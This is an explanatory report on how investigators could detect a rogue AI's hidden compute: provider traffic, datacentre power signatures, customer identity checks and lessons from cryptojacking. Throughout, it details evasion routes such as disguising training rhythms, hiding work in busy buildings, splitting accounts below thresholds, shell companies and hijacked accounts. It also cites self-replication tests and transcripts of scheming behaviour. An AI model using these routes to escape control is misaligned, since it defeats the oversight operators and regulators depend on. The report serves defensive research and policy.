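Telemetry can reveal a mismatch between how a chip is used and what somebody declared. For example, a chip listed as idle might be running a language model, or a job approved as video processing might look like training. A mismatch is less informative when a legitimate training job also includes a lot of inference, as some do when a model learns from its own attempts at a task. An AI that ran a little inference inside such a job might not change the overall pattern enough for anyone to notice. Rahman and Tajdari tested the reverse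 case, training hidden among inference.

### Watching the traffic to model providers

Requests to a model carry information that chip readings lack, including which account made them and when. Bollinger and colleagues argue that this traffic is the best place to look. They asked what an outside investigator could find from public or partly public sources. They interviewed 14 people anonymously, from fields such as AI security, model deployment, cybersecurity and open-source investigation. From the interviews and published research, they identified 12 observable traces and rated each for feasibility and value in detection.

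| Trace | Feasibility | Detection value |
|---|---|---|
| Users' transcripts of manipulative or disobedient behaviour | High | High |
| Doing far more than a task needs, or using skills out of proportion to it | High | High |
| Traffic to providers of model inference | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies on other machines | Low (high with regulatory access) | High |
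| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records that show drift | High | Medium |
| Public code repositories and leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Databases of AI incidents | High | Medium |
| Software vendors' security | Medium | Medium |
| Recurring habits in how agents set up websites and servers | Medium | Medium |
| Unusual chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low |

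The ratings are expert judgements. The team knew of no confirmed cases of an AI escaping control, so nobody has measured detection or false-alarm rates for these traces on such cases. The transcripts have the most evidence behind them. Bollinger and colleagues cite a project at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that found 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behaviour in more than 183,000 published transcripts. Those incidents show what AI systems wrote and did in users' sessions, but are of little use for judging how well compute or network records would work.

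Watching network traffic can help detect rogue agents because leading models need so much hardware. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, said that a system with the abilities of a leading model needs at least eight to sixteen chips, and that some designs need 72 or more. Few organisations can run many such systems, so an agent on an ordinary computer has to rely on one of theirs. The agent's requests are encrypted, but an observer on the network can see where they go. The director called watching this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today."

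That is one person's opinion, and other interviewees gave reasons to doubt it. A security engineer said that in years of trying to flag abnormal behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that", and that lists of known threats compiled by people had worked better. A software engineer thought it futile to look for technical differences between agents and people, and recommended monitoring agents as one would human attackers. Bollinger and colleagues themselves accept that legitimate developers now send so much of this traffic that volume alone is an unreliable sign, and that only unusual scale or timing would stand out.

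Token volumes support those who doubt that usage records would reveal a rogue agent. A highly active agent that writes 5 million tokens a day writes 150 million a month. Google's monthly volume of 3.2 quadrillion tokens equals the output of about 21 million such agents.

An AI could also avoid the large providers by running a model on rented or stolen chips, but this would leave more evidence in the hardware records. At the earlier rental price, 72 chips cost about $6,800 a day, which would stand out on most accounts. Provider traffic and chip records therefore complement each other, since an AI that depends on a very capable model has to either use a provider or run the model on chips like these. A model on a personal computer could escape both kinds of record, though the interviewees thought such models were very limited in early 2026.

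Some observers can learn more than others from traffic to model providers. An outsider sees an encrypted connection to a popular service and can conclude very little from it. The owner of a network knows what each machine is for, and could reasonably ask why a payroll server had started sending requests to a language model. The provider can see the account, the number of tokens and sometimes the text, so it could notice that a customer's API key was suddenly in use day and night. But it may not know what the customer has authorised, and would often have to ask. Outside investigators would benefit only if the provider shared what it knows. One interviewee thought companies "deeply unlikely" to do this voluntarily, and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get the data.

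## Can power draw give away hidden computing?

Power measurements reveal hidden training quite well in simulations and on single chips. But a rogue AI would mostly need inference, which these measurements are much less likely to reveal in a building that already draws power for inference.

An AI with administrator rights might falsify the chips' own power readings. A meter clamped around a power cable measures power draw independently of the chips, and an AI inside the data centre's computers could not alter the meter's readings as long as they went to a separate system.

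Owners can add such meters to existing data centres, but they have to decide how many. Baker and colleagues say that keeping errors small might take one sensor per chip, which would mean millions of devices worldwide. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. They think external sensors are most useful when a small fraction of undeclared compute matters little. The sensors are therefore poorly suited to detecting a rogue AI, which may need only a small fraction.

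### The rhythm of training

When many chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results, about once a second. The computing phase takes 55–80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. Because the chips work in sync, the whole building's power draw rises and falls with them. The swings are large enough that data-centre and grid operators treat them as an engineering problem. Inference lacks this steady rhythm because a server adds and removes users' requests at every step.

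In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether they could detect this rhythm with one meter on a building. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated one. One large training run took 90% of the peak power, while four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adjust existing models, shared the rest. They also simulated the same building with inference in place of the large run. They generated 200 five-minute recordings of each kind and set the alarm so that 1% of the recordings without the large run would trigger it.

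A standard test, which checks for a sharp peak at one frequency, detected 98% of the training runs when their rhythm stayed constant. In practice the rhythm drifts, because every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. Drift spreads the peak over many frequencies. The detection rate fell to 59% when the rhythm typically drifted by 0.1 cycles a second, and to 23% at 0.4 cycles a second.

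Kimpson and colleagues' tracker follows the rhythm as it moves, using a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It divides each recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. Within each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the median for that frame. It then looks for the path through the frames, with one frequency per frame, that has the highest score:

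score = (total strength along the path − number of steps between frequencies) ÷ number of frames

The strengths are on a logarithmic scale, and each step to a neighbouring frequency carries a one-point penalty. The path can therefore follow a slowly drifting rhythm. In an inference recording, the strongest frequency jumps at random, and the penalties for following it keep the score low. One such recording scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

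The tracker detected every training run when the rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 cycles a second, and 96% of runs when it drifted by 1.5 cycles a second, the largest drift tested.

A simple meter is enough for detection if it takes two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second had a similar effect, because each average covers roughly one whole cycle and smooths it out. A meter that filters out fast variations before taking its readings would need about 3.4 readings a second. Hourly electricity totals would not show the rhythm.

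### How far to trust the simulation

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power draw. Kimpson and colleagues have since provided one, though only for a simulated building. They based the simulated training on published measurements, but they designed the simulated inference themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. An owner would need to recalibrate the alarm using recordings from its own building, taken when nobody was training a model.

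The tracker responds to any steady rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues tested three more elaborate classifiers on five simulated workloads that did not train a model. Each classifier labelled at least 97% of the recordings of every workload as training. One workload was a non-AI calculation that repeated in a loop, and another was inference with requests arriving in regular bursts. A chip's own power controller can also produce a steady rhythm. An owner could list the known rhythms in its building and discount them, but would then be more likely to miss a training run with the same rhythm.

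Equipment that stores energy to smooth a building's demand could remove the rhythm before it reached the meter. Data centres may install such equipment simply to protect the grid. A second meter between the storage and the chips would still pick up the rhythm.

The method is best suited to a data centre that should only be serving customers, where a large training run would be out of place. In a developer's training cluster, steady rhythms in power draw are normal. Small training runs, each using about 1.25% of peak power, were present in the simulation's innocent recordings as well, so a rogue AI's training run of that size could pass for background. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, that would be a job on roughly 1,250 chips.

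### What disguise costs

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of disguising the training rhythm, at a total of 46 settings. The tracker still detected at least 95% of the recordings at 43 of those settings.

A later variant was the most effective disguise, hiding training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows. It did not slow the chips down, but the model learned less from the same amount of text, so reaching the same result took 93% more compute. A weaker disguise hid training in 55% of windows and took 267% more compute. These compute increases come from a model with only 30 million weights and may differ for a large one.

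A large training run lasts far longer than five minutes, so weak evidence from many five-minute windows can add up. A day contains 288 of these windows. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a building with no hidden training run would trigger about three alarms a day. A training run that triggered an alarm in 10% of windows would produce nearly 30.

Kimpson and colleagues combined the scores from successive windows in a test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. Within six hours, the test caught every run that used the weaker disguise. Against the most effective disguise, it caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would probably not have caught most of the remaining 13%, because the evidence in nearly all of those runs was not growing.

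A rogue AI that used the best disguise would have to steal or buy almost twice as much compute to get the same result. The extra compute would make it easier to find in bills and usage records, even if power readings didn't reveal it.

### Measuring at the chip

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports real measurements, although from only one chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and recorded ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including the chip sitting idle. Their classifier told training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

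The probe and the building meter pick up different parts of training. A chip training alone doesn't exchange results with other chips, so the slow rhythm is very faint. Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm changed the power draw of a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, by only about 0.4%. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the clearest sign was the moment in each training step when the chip updates the weights. Memory speed probably limits this update, so the chip briefly draws less power.

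They also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises, which slowed training by 28–69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48–88% for the fourth, depending on the model. The fourth disguise made small adjustments to a model, the same kind of training that the telemetry classifier often missed. Adding a rule based on the dip in power raised the detection rate to at least 98%.

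These results are more direct evidence than a simulation, but the method would be harder to use on a large scale. A slower probe would work, since the classifier did nearly as well with about 39,000 readings a second, but someone would have to fit a probe to every chip and protect it from tampering. The experiment also does not show whether a classifier trained on one chip works on other chip models.

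### Inference in a building made for it

A rogue AI that only ran inference would not produce the slow rhythm or the dips from updating weights. In a data centre that serves a language model, one extra server among thousands would change the building's power draw less than ordinary changes in demand do.

Total energy use might seem more promising, since all computing uses electricity. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work could go unnoticed in a chip's total. They divide the energy into three parts:

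total energy = authorised operations × energy per authorised operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

The meter measures only the total power draw. The energy per operation depends partly on the format in which the chip stores numbers and on which numbers it multiplies. On an A100, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, or trillionths of a joule. Even for a known format, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

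If an A100's authorised work uses 42% of its capacity, that work could draw from 144 to 287 watts, and uncertainty about the overhead widens the range by another 41 watts. An inspector who has to allow for the highest draw can't rule out that 184 watts went to something else. At the lowest energy per operation that Kimpson and colleagues measured for hidden work, 184 watts would power 1.16 times the chip's entire normal capacity. The figure can exceed one because some number formats allow more operations a second.

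That is a worst case that probably no real job could reach. But in an experiment with pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one job did hidden work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity, so a meter alone could miss a great deal. Extra checks, such as running the authorised job again and measuring its energy use, reduced the worst case to 5.9%. This figure relies on several further assumptions, including that the inspector knows the chip's clock speed, which Kimpson and colleagues say no inspector can reliably check today. They also have no equivalent figure for a whole building. If 5.9% did apply to a cluster of 100,000 chips, the hidden work could equal the capacity of 5,900 chips.

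Detecting work on a chip that should be idle is much easier. The idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, while a fully loaded one in the group's other study drew about 370. If a whole rack should be idle, a meter on its power supply could show that it was working, even if an AI had altered the rack's own records. The owner would still need a trustworthy list of which racks should be in use.

An owner can also record what authorised work normally looks like and check for anything different. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this with a probe on an H200. Kimpson fitted a detector to recordings of a chip reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle, without giving it any examples of training. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained disguised training. In a day of recordings, it caught all 188 episodes of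 training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of authorised work.

An alarm from this detector means that the work is unfamiliar, whether or not it is training, so the detector could also help catch some hidden inference. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference recordings, the detector flagged all prompt reading, because reading a prompt and generating text load the chip differently. The detector might also flag a language model running on a chip approved for some other job, but it would probably not flag a rogue agent sending ordinary requests to the approved model. Kimpson did not test either case.

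The detector also depends on the quality of its reference recordings. When a similar check relied on a short recording from one day, it flagged 29% of the same authorised work on other days. More seriously, if unauthorised work is running during the recording, the detector can learn to treat it as normal and later miss it without any sign of a fault. An owner who suspects that an AI is already in its systems would have trouble making a clean recording. Kimpson recommends testing the detector regularly with work that should set it off. A company that serves many models would also need far more recordings than this experiment, which used one small model.

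### Searching for undeclared data centres

Nobody can install a meter without knowing where the chips are. Baker and colleagues discuss how states could look for undeclared AI data centres. Satellite and infrared images could identify sites to inspect. Companies that supply specialised equipment could disclose their sales, and news reports or social media posts might mention construction. Baker and colleagues treat these methods as supplementary, because each is limited in scope or possible to evade. But evading one method can increase the risk of detection by another. For example, few companies have experience building data centres underwater, so hiding a site there would mean relying on people who might report it.

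Electricity supply is one of the better clues to a large site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that such sites need large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. States may also be more willing to share electricity data than other intelligence, because it is less sensitive.

*How to Catch a GPU* estimates how the clues weaken as a site gets smaller:

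| H100-class chips | Power | Typical cooling | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | In electricity records, cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chip factories |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | Millions of ordinary commercial buildings |

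The 10 MW site stands out from above because it has far more cooling equipment than most buildings its size. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a test in which a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder, and even a site with 100,000 chips could conceivably stay hidden. A site that generates its own electricity would not appear in a utility's records.

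Heat can also provide some evidence. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a working data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day, which thermal imaging could detect. But ordinary satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is running AI. For underwater data centres, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that thermal detection would probably work only in very shallow or calm water, and that construction, maintenance and sound are more promising signs.

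Another approach is to trace chips to their owners. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounted for only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips when *How to Catch a GPU* used it, but Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million chips to their owners. The paper estimates that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for.

A rogue AI building its own large data centre would need people to buy the equipment, construct the building and repair the chips, and any of them could expose it. If the AI instead stole or rented compute in existing data centres, a search for undeclared buildings would not find it.

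Spreading the work over many sites makes it even harder to find. Baker and colleagues warn that inspections become less effective as developers get better at training one model across many small clusters. Whistleblowers and records of who has owned each chip could still help. But if training worked well on thousands of consumer devices, even sensors on AI chips would not detect it.

Inference is easier to spread across many sites, and a single 10 kW server draws only a tenth as much power as the smallest site in the table. Nobody could find it from a satellite, but the building's owner might notice it on the electricity bill. Running around the clock, it would use 240 kWh a day, which would stand out for a small office but not for a hospital.

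## What would customer identity checks add?

Identity checks would give an investigator a real person to ask about unexplained compute use. They could expose an AI that had invented a customer, but they are much weaker against an AI using a real person's account. The main proposal for thorough checks covers only very large customers, so it would not apply to an AI that rented one server.

### From an odd bill to a named person

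Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking. Lawfare notes that many countries require banks to vet customers and report suspicious transactions, in order to combat money laundering and terrorist financing.

Cloud providers already collect some of the same information. According to Heim and colleagues, it can include identity documents, bank details and tax numbers, as well as the location, time zone and device type for each login. But a customer could fake many of these details unless the provider verifies them.

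*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists what a fuller customer record might hold. The record would include the customer's legal identity, such as a company's registration, address and directors. It would also name the beneficial owners, who have substantial control of the company or own at least a quarter of it, and state the purpose of the computing. An unclear source of funding would count as a warning sign.

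Suppose a small translation company normally rents one eight-chip server, and its account suddenly starts using nine, at about $6,800 a day. If the provider has only an email address and a card number, it can only contact whoever controls the account, which might be the AI. With a KYC record, it can phone a director whose identity it has already verified, check whether the stated purpose covers the extra servers, and ask who is paying for them. Heim and colleagues compare such questions to a bank asking a client to explain a suspicious transaction. The call could reveal that the director has never heard of the extra servers, which a power meter could not show.

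The checks might also stop an AI before it rents anything. An AI has no passport, date of birth or home address, so it would have to invent them or use someone else's. In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks compute to copy itself, and they want measures to ensure that anyone accessing compute is a legitimate legal entity.

### A running total with warnings

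The footnote is a small part of Egan and Heim's proposal, which would require companies that rent out AI chips to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on any customer whose total compute passed a threshold. They mainly wanted the US government to learn who was developing the most powerful models, and to stop foreign militaries from renting chips they were not allowed to buy.

The provider would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours. It already bills by the chip-hour, and it could convert the total into operations without looking at the customer's code or data. Warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold would give it time to start the checks. If a customer reached the threshold without completing the checks, the provider would cut off access.

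Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, a leading model of 2023 that cost an estimated $50 million to train. As an example, the threshold could be 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act adds duties for developers. That is about 7 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of peak speed, or $27 million at the rental price used earlier. The two warnings would then come at 3.5 million and 5.6 million chip-hours.

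Providers would usually know about such customers well before the first warning, because orders this large usually go through a salesperson. Egan and Heim think providers may already do something like KYC on these orders to make sure they get paid.

After the checks, the provider would also keep watching for use that didn't match the stated purpose, such as training by a customer who had described only inference. It might report a customer with unclear funding, or one who asked for far more compute than leading models normally need. A rogue AI trying to train a successor could show several of these signs.

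A customer could try to stay under the threshold by dividing its work between accounts or providers. Banks have the same problem with people who break up large transactions to avoid a reporting limit. Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare customer lists using a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which can reveal the names two lists share without revealing the rest. Competitors that exchange information may violate US antitrust law, so Egan and Heim also recommend official guidance on what it allows.

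### Why small rentals would pass

The table shows how some of the earlier examples compare with a threshold of 7 million chip-hours.

| Job | Chip-hours | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Short replies to a million people | 4,400 | 0.06% |
| One eight-chip server for a year | 70,000 | 1% |
| Short replies to a billion people | 4.4 million | 64% |
| Training run of 10²⁶ operations | 69 million | 1,000% |

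A single server would take almost 50 years to trigger the first warning. Even an AI that wrote to a billion people would trigger only that warning, and only if it rented all its compute from one provider.

Egan and Heim set the threshold high to spare nearly all customers the paperwork. They expected most to use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. They left oversight of inference for later work and accepted that some dangerous models need too little compute for the scheme to cover them.

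*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, citing an analysis by RAND, a US research organisation, points out that identity checks do not have to depend on a compute threshold. Egan and Heim themselves raised the possibility of two tiers, with light checks on all cloud customers and thorough checks on those above the threshold. The light checks would probably matter more for finding a rogue AI, because they would at least require a name from a customer who rents only one server.

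### What the law requires

The United States came close to requiring light checks, though only for foreign customers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity rules for cloud providers, because foreign hackers were using American servers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal three years later as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

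According to the National Law Review and Heim and colleagues, the proposal mainly aimed to require providers and their foreign resellers to run a customer identification programme, let the department restrict a foreign customer's access, and require providers to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models. The Bureau of Industry and Security took comments until 29 April 2024.

The proposal appears never to have become a final rule. It rested partly on the 2023 executive order on AI, which the government revoked in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Congress was still considering a weaker measure in mid-2026. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) reports that two members had introduced a Cloud Security Act, which would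 let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

Since then, the government has mostly dealt with remote access through export controls on chips. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January allows case-by-case approval for exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. The buyer must run rigorous KYC checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list remote users with links to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Unlike Egan and Heim's proposal, the rule explicitly covers access for inference as well as training.

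A broader rule followed in November, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The rule aims to stop companies from getting around export controls by renting chips in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

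To comply with these rules, a data centre has to find out who ultimately owns its larger customers, and it might discover a company that exists only on paper. But the rules are about which country a customer belongs to. They are not aimed at an AI that rents a server in the name of an American company, and one server is unlikely to count as significant.

The EU's AI Act applies its compute-based duties to the developers of large models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that regulators there rely on developers' own compute figures and have no independent technical way to check them. Regulators would therefore receive no figure for a model that an AI trained in secret.

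### Whose account would the AI use?

An AI could get an account in several ways, and identity checks would work better against some than others. The last column gives rough judgements because no measured detection rates are available.

| Account holder | What the check would find | Chance of exposing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| An invented person or company | Details that official registries do not confirm | Good, if the provider consults the registries |
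| A shell company | A valid registration with an obscure owner | Moderate, and only with a thorough check |
| Another customer, whose account the AI has taken over | A real customer who passed the check earlier | Poor at first, good if the provider contacts the customer |
| A reseller of computing | The reseller's identity | Depends on the reseller's own checks |
| A willing human | A real person who confirms the order | Poor |

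Financial regulators have had trouble with shell companies too. Egan and Heim expect people to keep hiding behind them to get AI compute, and suggest that a government team could investigate and spot-check companies. Heim and colleagues mention that banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on high-risk clients. Such measures are realistic for a few very large customers, but no provider would commission a report on every customer who spends $750 a day.

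When an AI takes over an existing account, as criminals already do, the customer has already passed the identity check. The same is true when a company's own AI agent rents servers through the company's account without permission. In both cases, the provider can use the identity record to contact the customer, but something else, such as an unusual bill, has to raise suspicion first.

When a customer buys computing through a reseller, the cloud provider may know only who the reseller is. Egan and Heim propose that providers look into such arrangements where relevant, and the 2024 proposal would have extended the identity rules to foreign resellers of American cloud services.

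A person who willingly opens an account for a rogue AI is the hardest case for identity checks, because everything in the record may be true. But if investigators later link the account to an incident, they will have the name of somebody who knows what happened.

### Could an AI pass the checks by itself?

In April 2025, identity checks were one of the barriers that still stopped AI models from copying themselves without help. That month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks. They covered the steps a model would need to replicate on its own, including obtaining money and compute, copying out its weights and keeping the copies running.

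The models could rent servers from cloud providers and copy weights out of systems with simple protections. The best of the five tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. But the models struggled to pass KYC checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating by themselves, though they were improving rapidly.

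Those results are more than a year and a half old, and models have become much more capable since. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that current systems had "not fully demonstrated" the abilities needed to escape and gather resources autonomously, but that the gap was narrowing rapidly. They did not run a new test of identity checks. A check that stopped a model in early 2025 may not stop one today.

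One person could also get an AI past identity checks by opening an account for it, if the AI could do everything else itself. An AI that runs inside its developer's own data centre may not need a new account at all.

### Privacy, cost and other objections

Privacy was a prominent objection to the 2024 proposal. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American servers. But it argued that the rules would be ineffective and that collecting and sharing customers' information would create new privacy risks. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, said the proposal had "fatal flaws" and would harm users who value the privacy of sensitive information.

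Egan and Heim reply that their scheme would not require providers to see a customer's code or data. This is a good answer to the fear that providers would spy on their customers' work, but it does less to answer ITIF's concern, because the identity records would themselves be sensitive and a scheme that covered every small customer would create many of them.

Cost raises a similar problem. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the US in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime. They expect KYC for compute to be far cheaper because it would apply to a small number of customers at a few well-resourced providers. That argument depends on the high threshold. Lowering it enough to cover single servers would make the checks more useful against a rogue AI but would also make the objections about privacy and cost much stronger.

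Customers might also move to providers that ask fewer questions. ITIF warned that the 2024 rules would make American cloud companies less competitive, and Egan and Heim agree that the US would have limited influence if it acted alone. They propose common standards with countries that host many data centres, ultimately backed by the threat of withholding American chips. Until most providers took part, an AI that failed one provider's check could try another. For this reason, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates coordination between providers as the main difficulty with KYC, though it considers KYC achievable in the near term.

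The checks discussed so far apply to renting hardware, but an AI could instead buy answers from a company that runs the model for it. Heim and colleagues' proposal does not cover the sale of ready-made model access, though they say similar measures could help if governments wanted to regulate it. Without such measures, the AI in the earlier example could write to a million people without renting any hardware.

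Sellers of model access could also verify their customers, but they too would have to choose a threshold. For a seller the size of Google, a threshold of 100 billion tokens a year would mean checking a few thousand large businesses. The million conversations come to about 10 billion tokens if the seller counts only the model's replies, and about 126 billion if it also counts everything the model reads, so whether the campaign led to an identity check could depend on how the seller counts tokens.

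## What has the hunt for stolen computing taught?

Cryptojacking is the best-documented kind of compute theft. Mining leaves several distinctive traces, yet some miners have run for months or years before anyone stopped them. People who steal access to language models leave fewer traces, and a rogue AI could leave fewer still.

### What gives a miner away

Cryptocurrency mining pays people for running enormous amounts of repetitive arithmetic on computers. Many miners join a pool, a service that divides the work and the reward among them. A thief who mines on other people's machines earns more by controlling more of them and running them harder, while the victim pays for the electricity or the machine rental.

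In a cloud account, the first sign of theft may be a sudden order for expensive machines, because an attacker with one stolen login can create many of them automatically. A company that has always rented servers in Frankfurt would have reason to question fifty new ones in São Paulo, and if nobody does, the next sign is an unusually high bill.

Another sign is load that stays high day and night, but it is not fully reliable because miners can limit their processor use. In *CryptoGuard*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran such miners alongside ordinary web servers and databases. Some of the miners used about as much processor time as the legitimate programs, and some used less.

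A victim who owns the hardware might also notice noise, heat or a higher electricity bill. Akamai's *Cryptominers' Anatomy* suggests this is one reason miners favour cloud and hosting companies, where the victim is not near the machines. Universities are another common target, presumably because they have many computers that nobody is watching.

The most distinctive sign is traffic to a mining pool. The pool sends a job, the miner sends back a result, and the exchange repeats as long as the mining continues. Encryption hides the content of these messages, but their sizes and timing still form a pattern.

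### How long miners go unnoticed

Xi, Fu and colleagues (2025) report some of the best measurements in *MineShark*. From March to December 2023, they monitored traffic between a university campus and the internet, alongside the commercial security systems already in use there. Their classifier looked for the repeating pattern of mining-pool traffic. When it flagged a connection, their software could contact the outside address to check whether it behaved like a pool.

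MineShark found 105 mining pools before the commercial systems did. Those systems detected pools an average of five days later when the traffic was unencrypted and 19 days later when it was encrypted. They never detected 13 of the pools, which stayed active for a median of 26 days and a maximum of 98.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the commercial systems. When they blocked a pool first, MineShark had no traffic left to examine, so the 105 include only those MineShark detected first. But the delays start at MineShark's first detection, so the mining may have lasted longer than the delays.

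Other miners have lasted much longer. Park and colleagues mention one called WatchDog that ran undetected for two years. *Akamai tool disrupts cryptominer botnets* (Harme, 2025) reports that a network of hijacked machines had been mining for six years when Akamai disrupted it, although somebody may have noticed it earlier. These are only the miners that defenders eventually found.

### Detection rates in tests and in use

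Published detection rates for mining are often very high, but they can fall sharply when other researchers retest the detectors. *CJ-Sniffer* (Feng, Li and Sisodia, 2022) reported accuracy of over 99% for a detector that uses the timing of network messages. Xi and colleagues retested it and three other detectors, MineHunter, IoT-Light and Crypto-Aegis, first on ordinary mining traffic and then on disguised traffic of a kind the detectors had not been trained on.

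| Detector | Ordinary mining | Disguised mining |
|---|---|---|
| CJ-Sniffer | 84% / 2.4% | 15% / 2.4% |
| MineHunter | 77% / 9.2% | 79% / 9.2% |
| IoT-Light | 99% / 3.2% | 90% / 85% |
| Crypto-Aegis | 88% / 0.7% | 67% / 0.7% |
| MineShark | 95% / 0.3% | 97% / 0.3% |

IoT-Light still caught most of the disguised mining, but only because it flagged nearly everything. MineShark did best, though its own developers ran the comparison.

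Even MineShark performed differently on the live network than in testing. One updated version had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% in testing, but after Xi and colleagues installed it, the share of traffic it flagged rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, while the number of mining addresses it found tripled. The system was usable because its automatic checks removed more than 99.3% of the false alarms, leaving about 100 suspicious addresses a day. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also contacts suspicious addresses to weed out false alarms. A defender looking for a rogue AI has no equivalent check, because contacting a model provider would only confirm that it is a model provider.

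Software on the victim's machine can look for mining more directly. Park and colleagues' CryptoGuard monitors system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. It first checks whether a machine is infected, then looks for the program responsible. On 123 real samples of mining malware, it scored 96% at the first stage and 92% at the second, on a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. It used only 0.06% of the processor's time, so a company could run it on all its machines.

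Researchers still have little public data from real clouds. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (Chakravorty and Elsayed, 2026) found no public dataset of cloud cryptojacking, so it tested six common methods on two collections of other network attacks. On one collection, accuracy was above 99.5% when the test attacks resembled the training examples. On a test that included new types of attack, accuracy fell to 77–80% and the methods caught only 61–68% of attacks.

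One method scored almost 100% on the other collection until the researchers removed the time stamps. The attacks had taken place in separate blocks of time, so the method could identify them from the time stamps alone. After the researchers removed other giveaways too, five of the six methods caught 97% of attacks, but about 57% of their alerts were false because attacks were rare.

These results are a useful warning about any detector for rogue AI, though they show little about mining itself. Defenders can learn from plenty of real miners but have very few examples of rogue AI, so almost everything a rogue AI detector encountered would differ from the examples used to build it.

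### Stolen access to language models

In LLMjacking, a thief uses a stolen key or login to send requests straight to the model provider, without contacting a mining pool that could reveal the theft. The requests may never cross the victim's network, in which case a system like MineShark installed there would not detect them.

The cloud security company Sysdig coined the term in May 2024, when Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, described attackers who had stolen cloud credentials and meant to sell other people access to the models. Sysdig calculated what this could cost a victim whose account reached its limit of 500,000 tokens a minute in four regions, at an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens:

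500 × $0.016 × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

Later that year, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the figure to more than $100,000 a day for a victim with access to newer models. Both figures are worst-case calculations, not actual bills.

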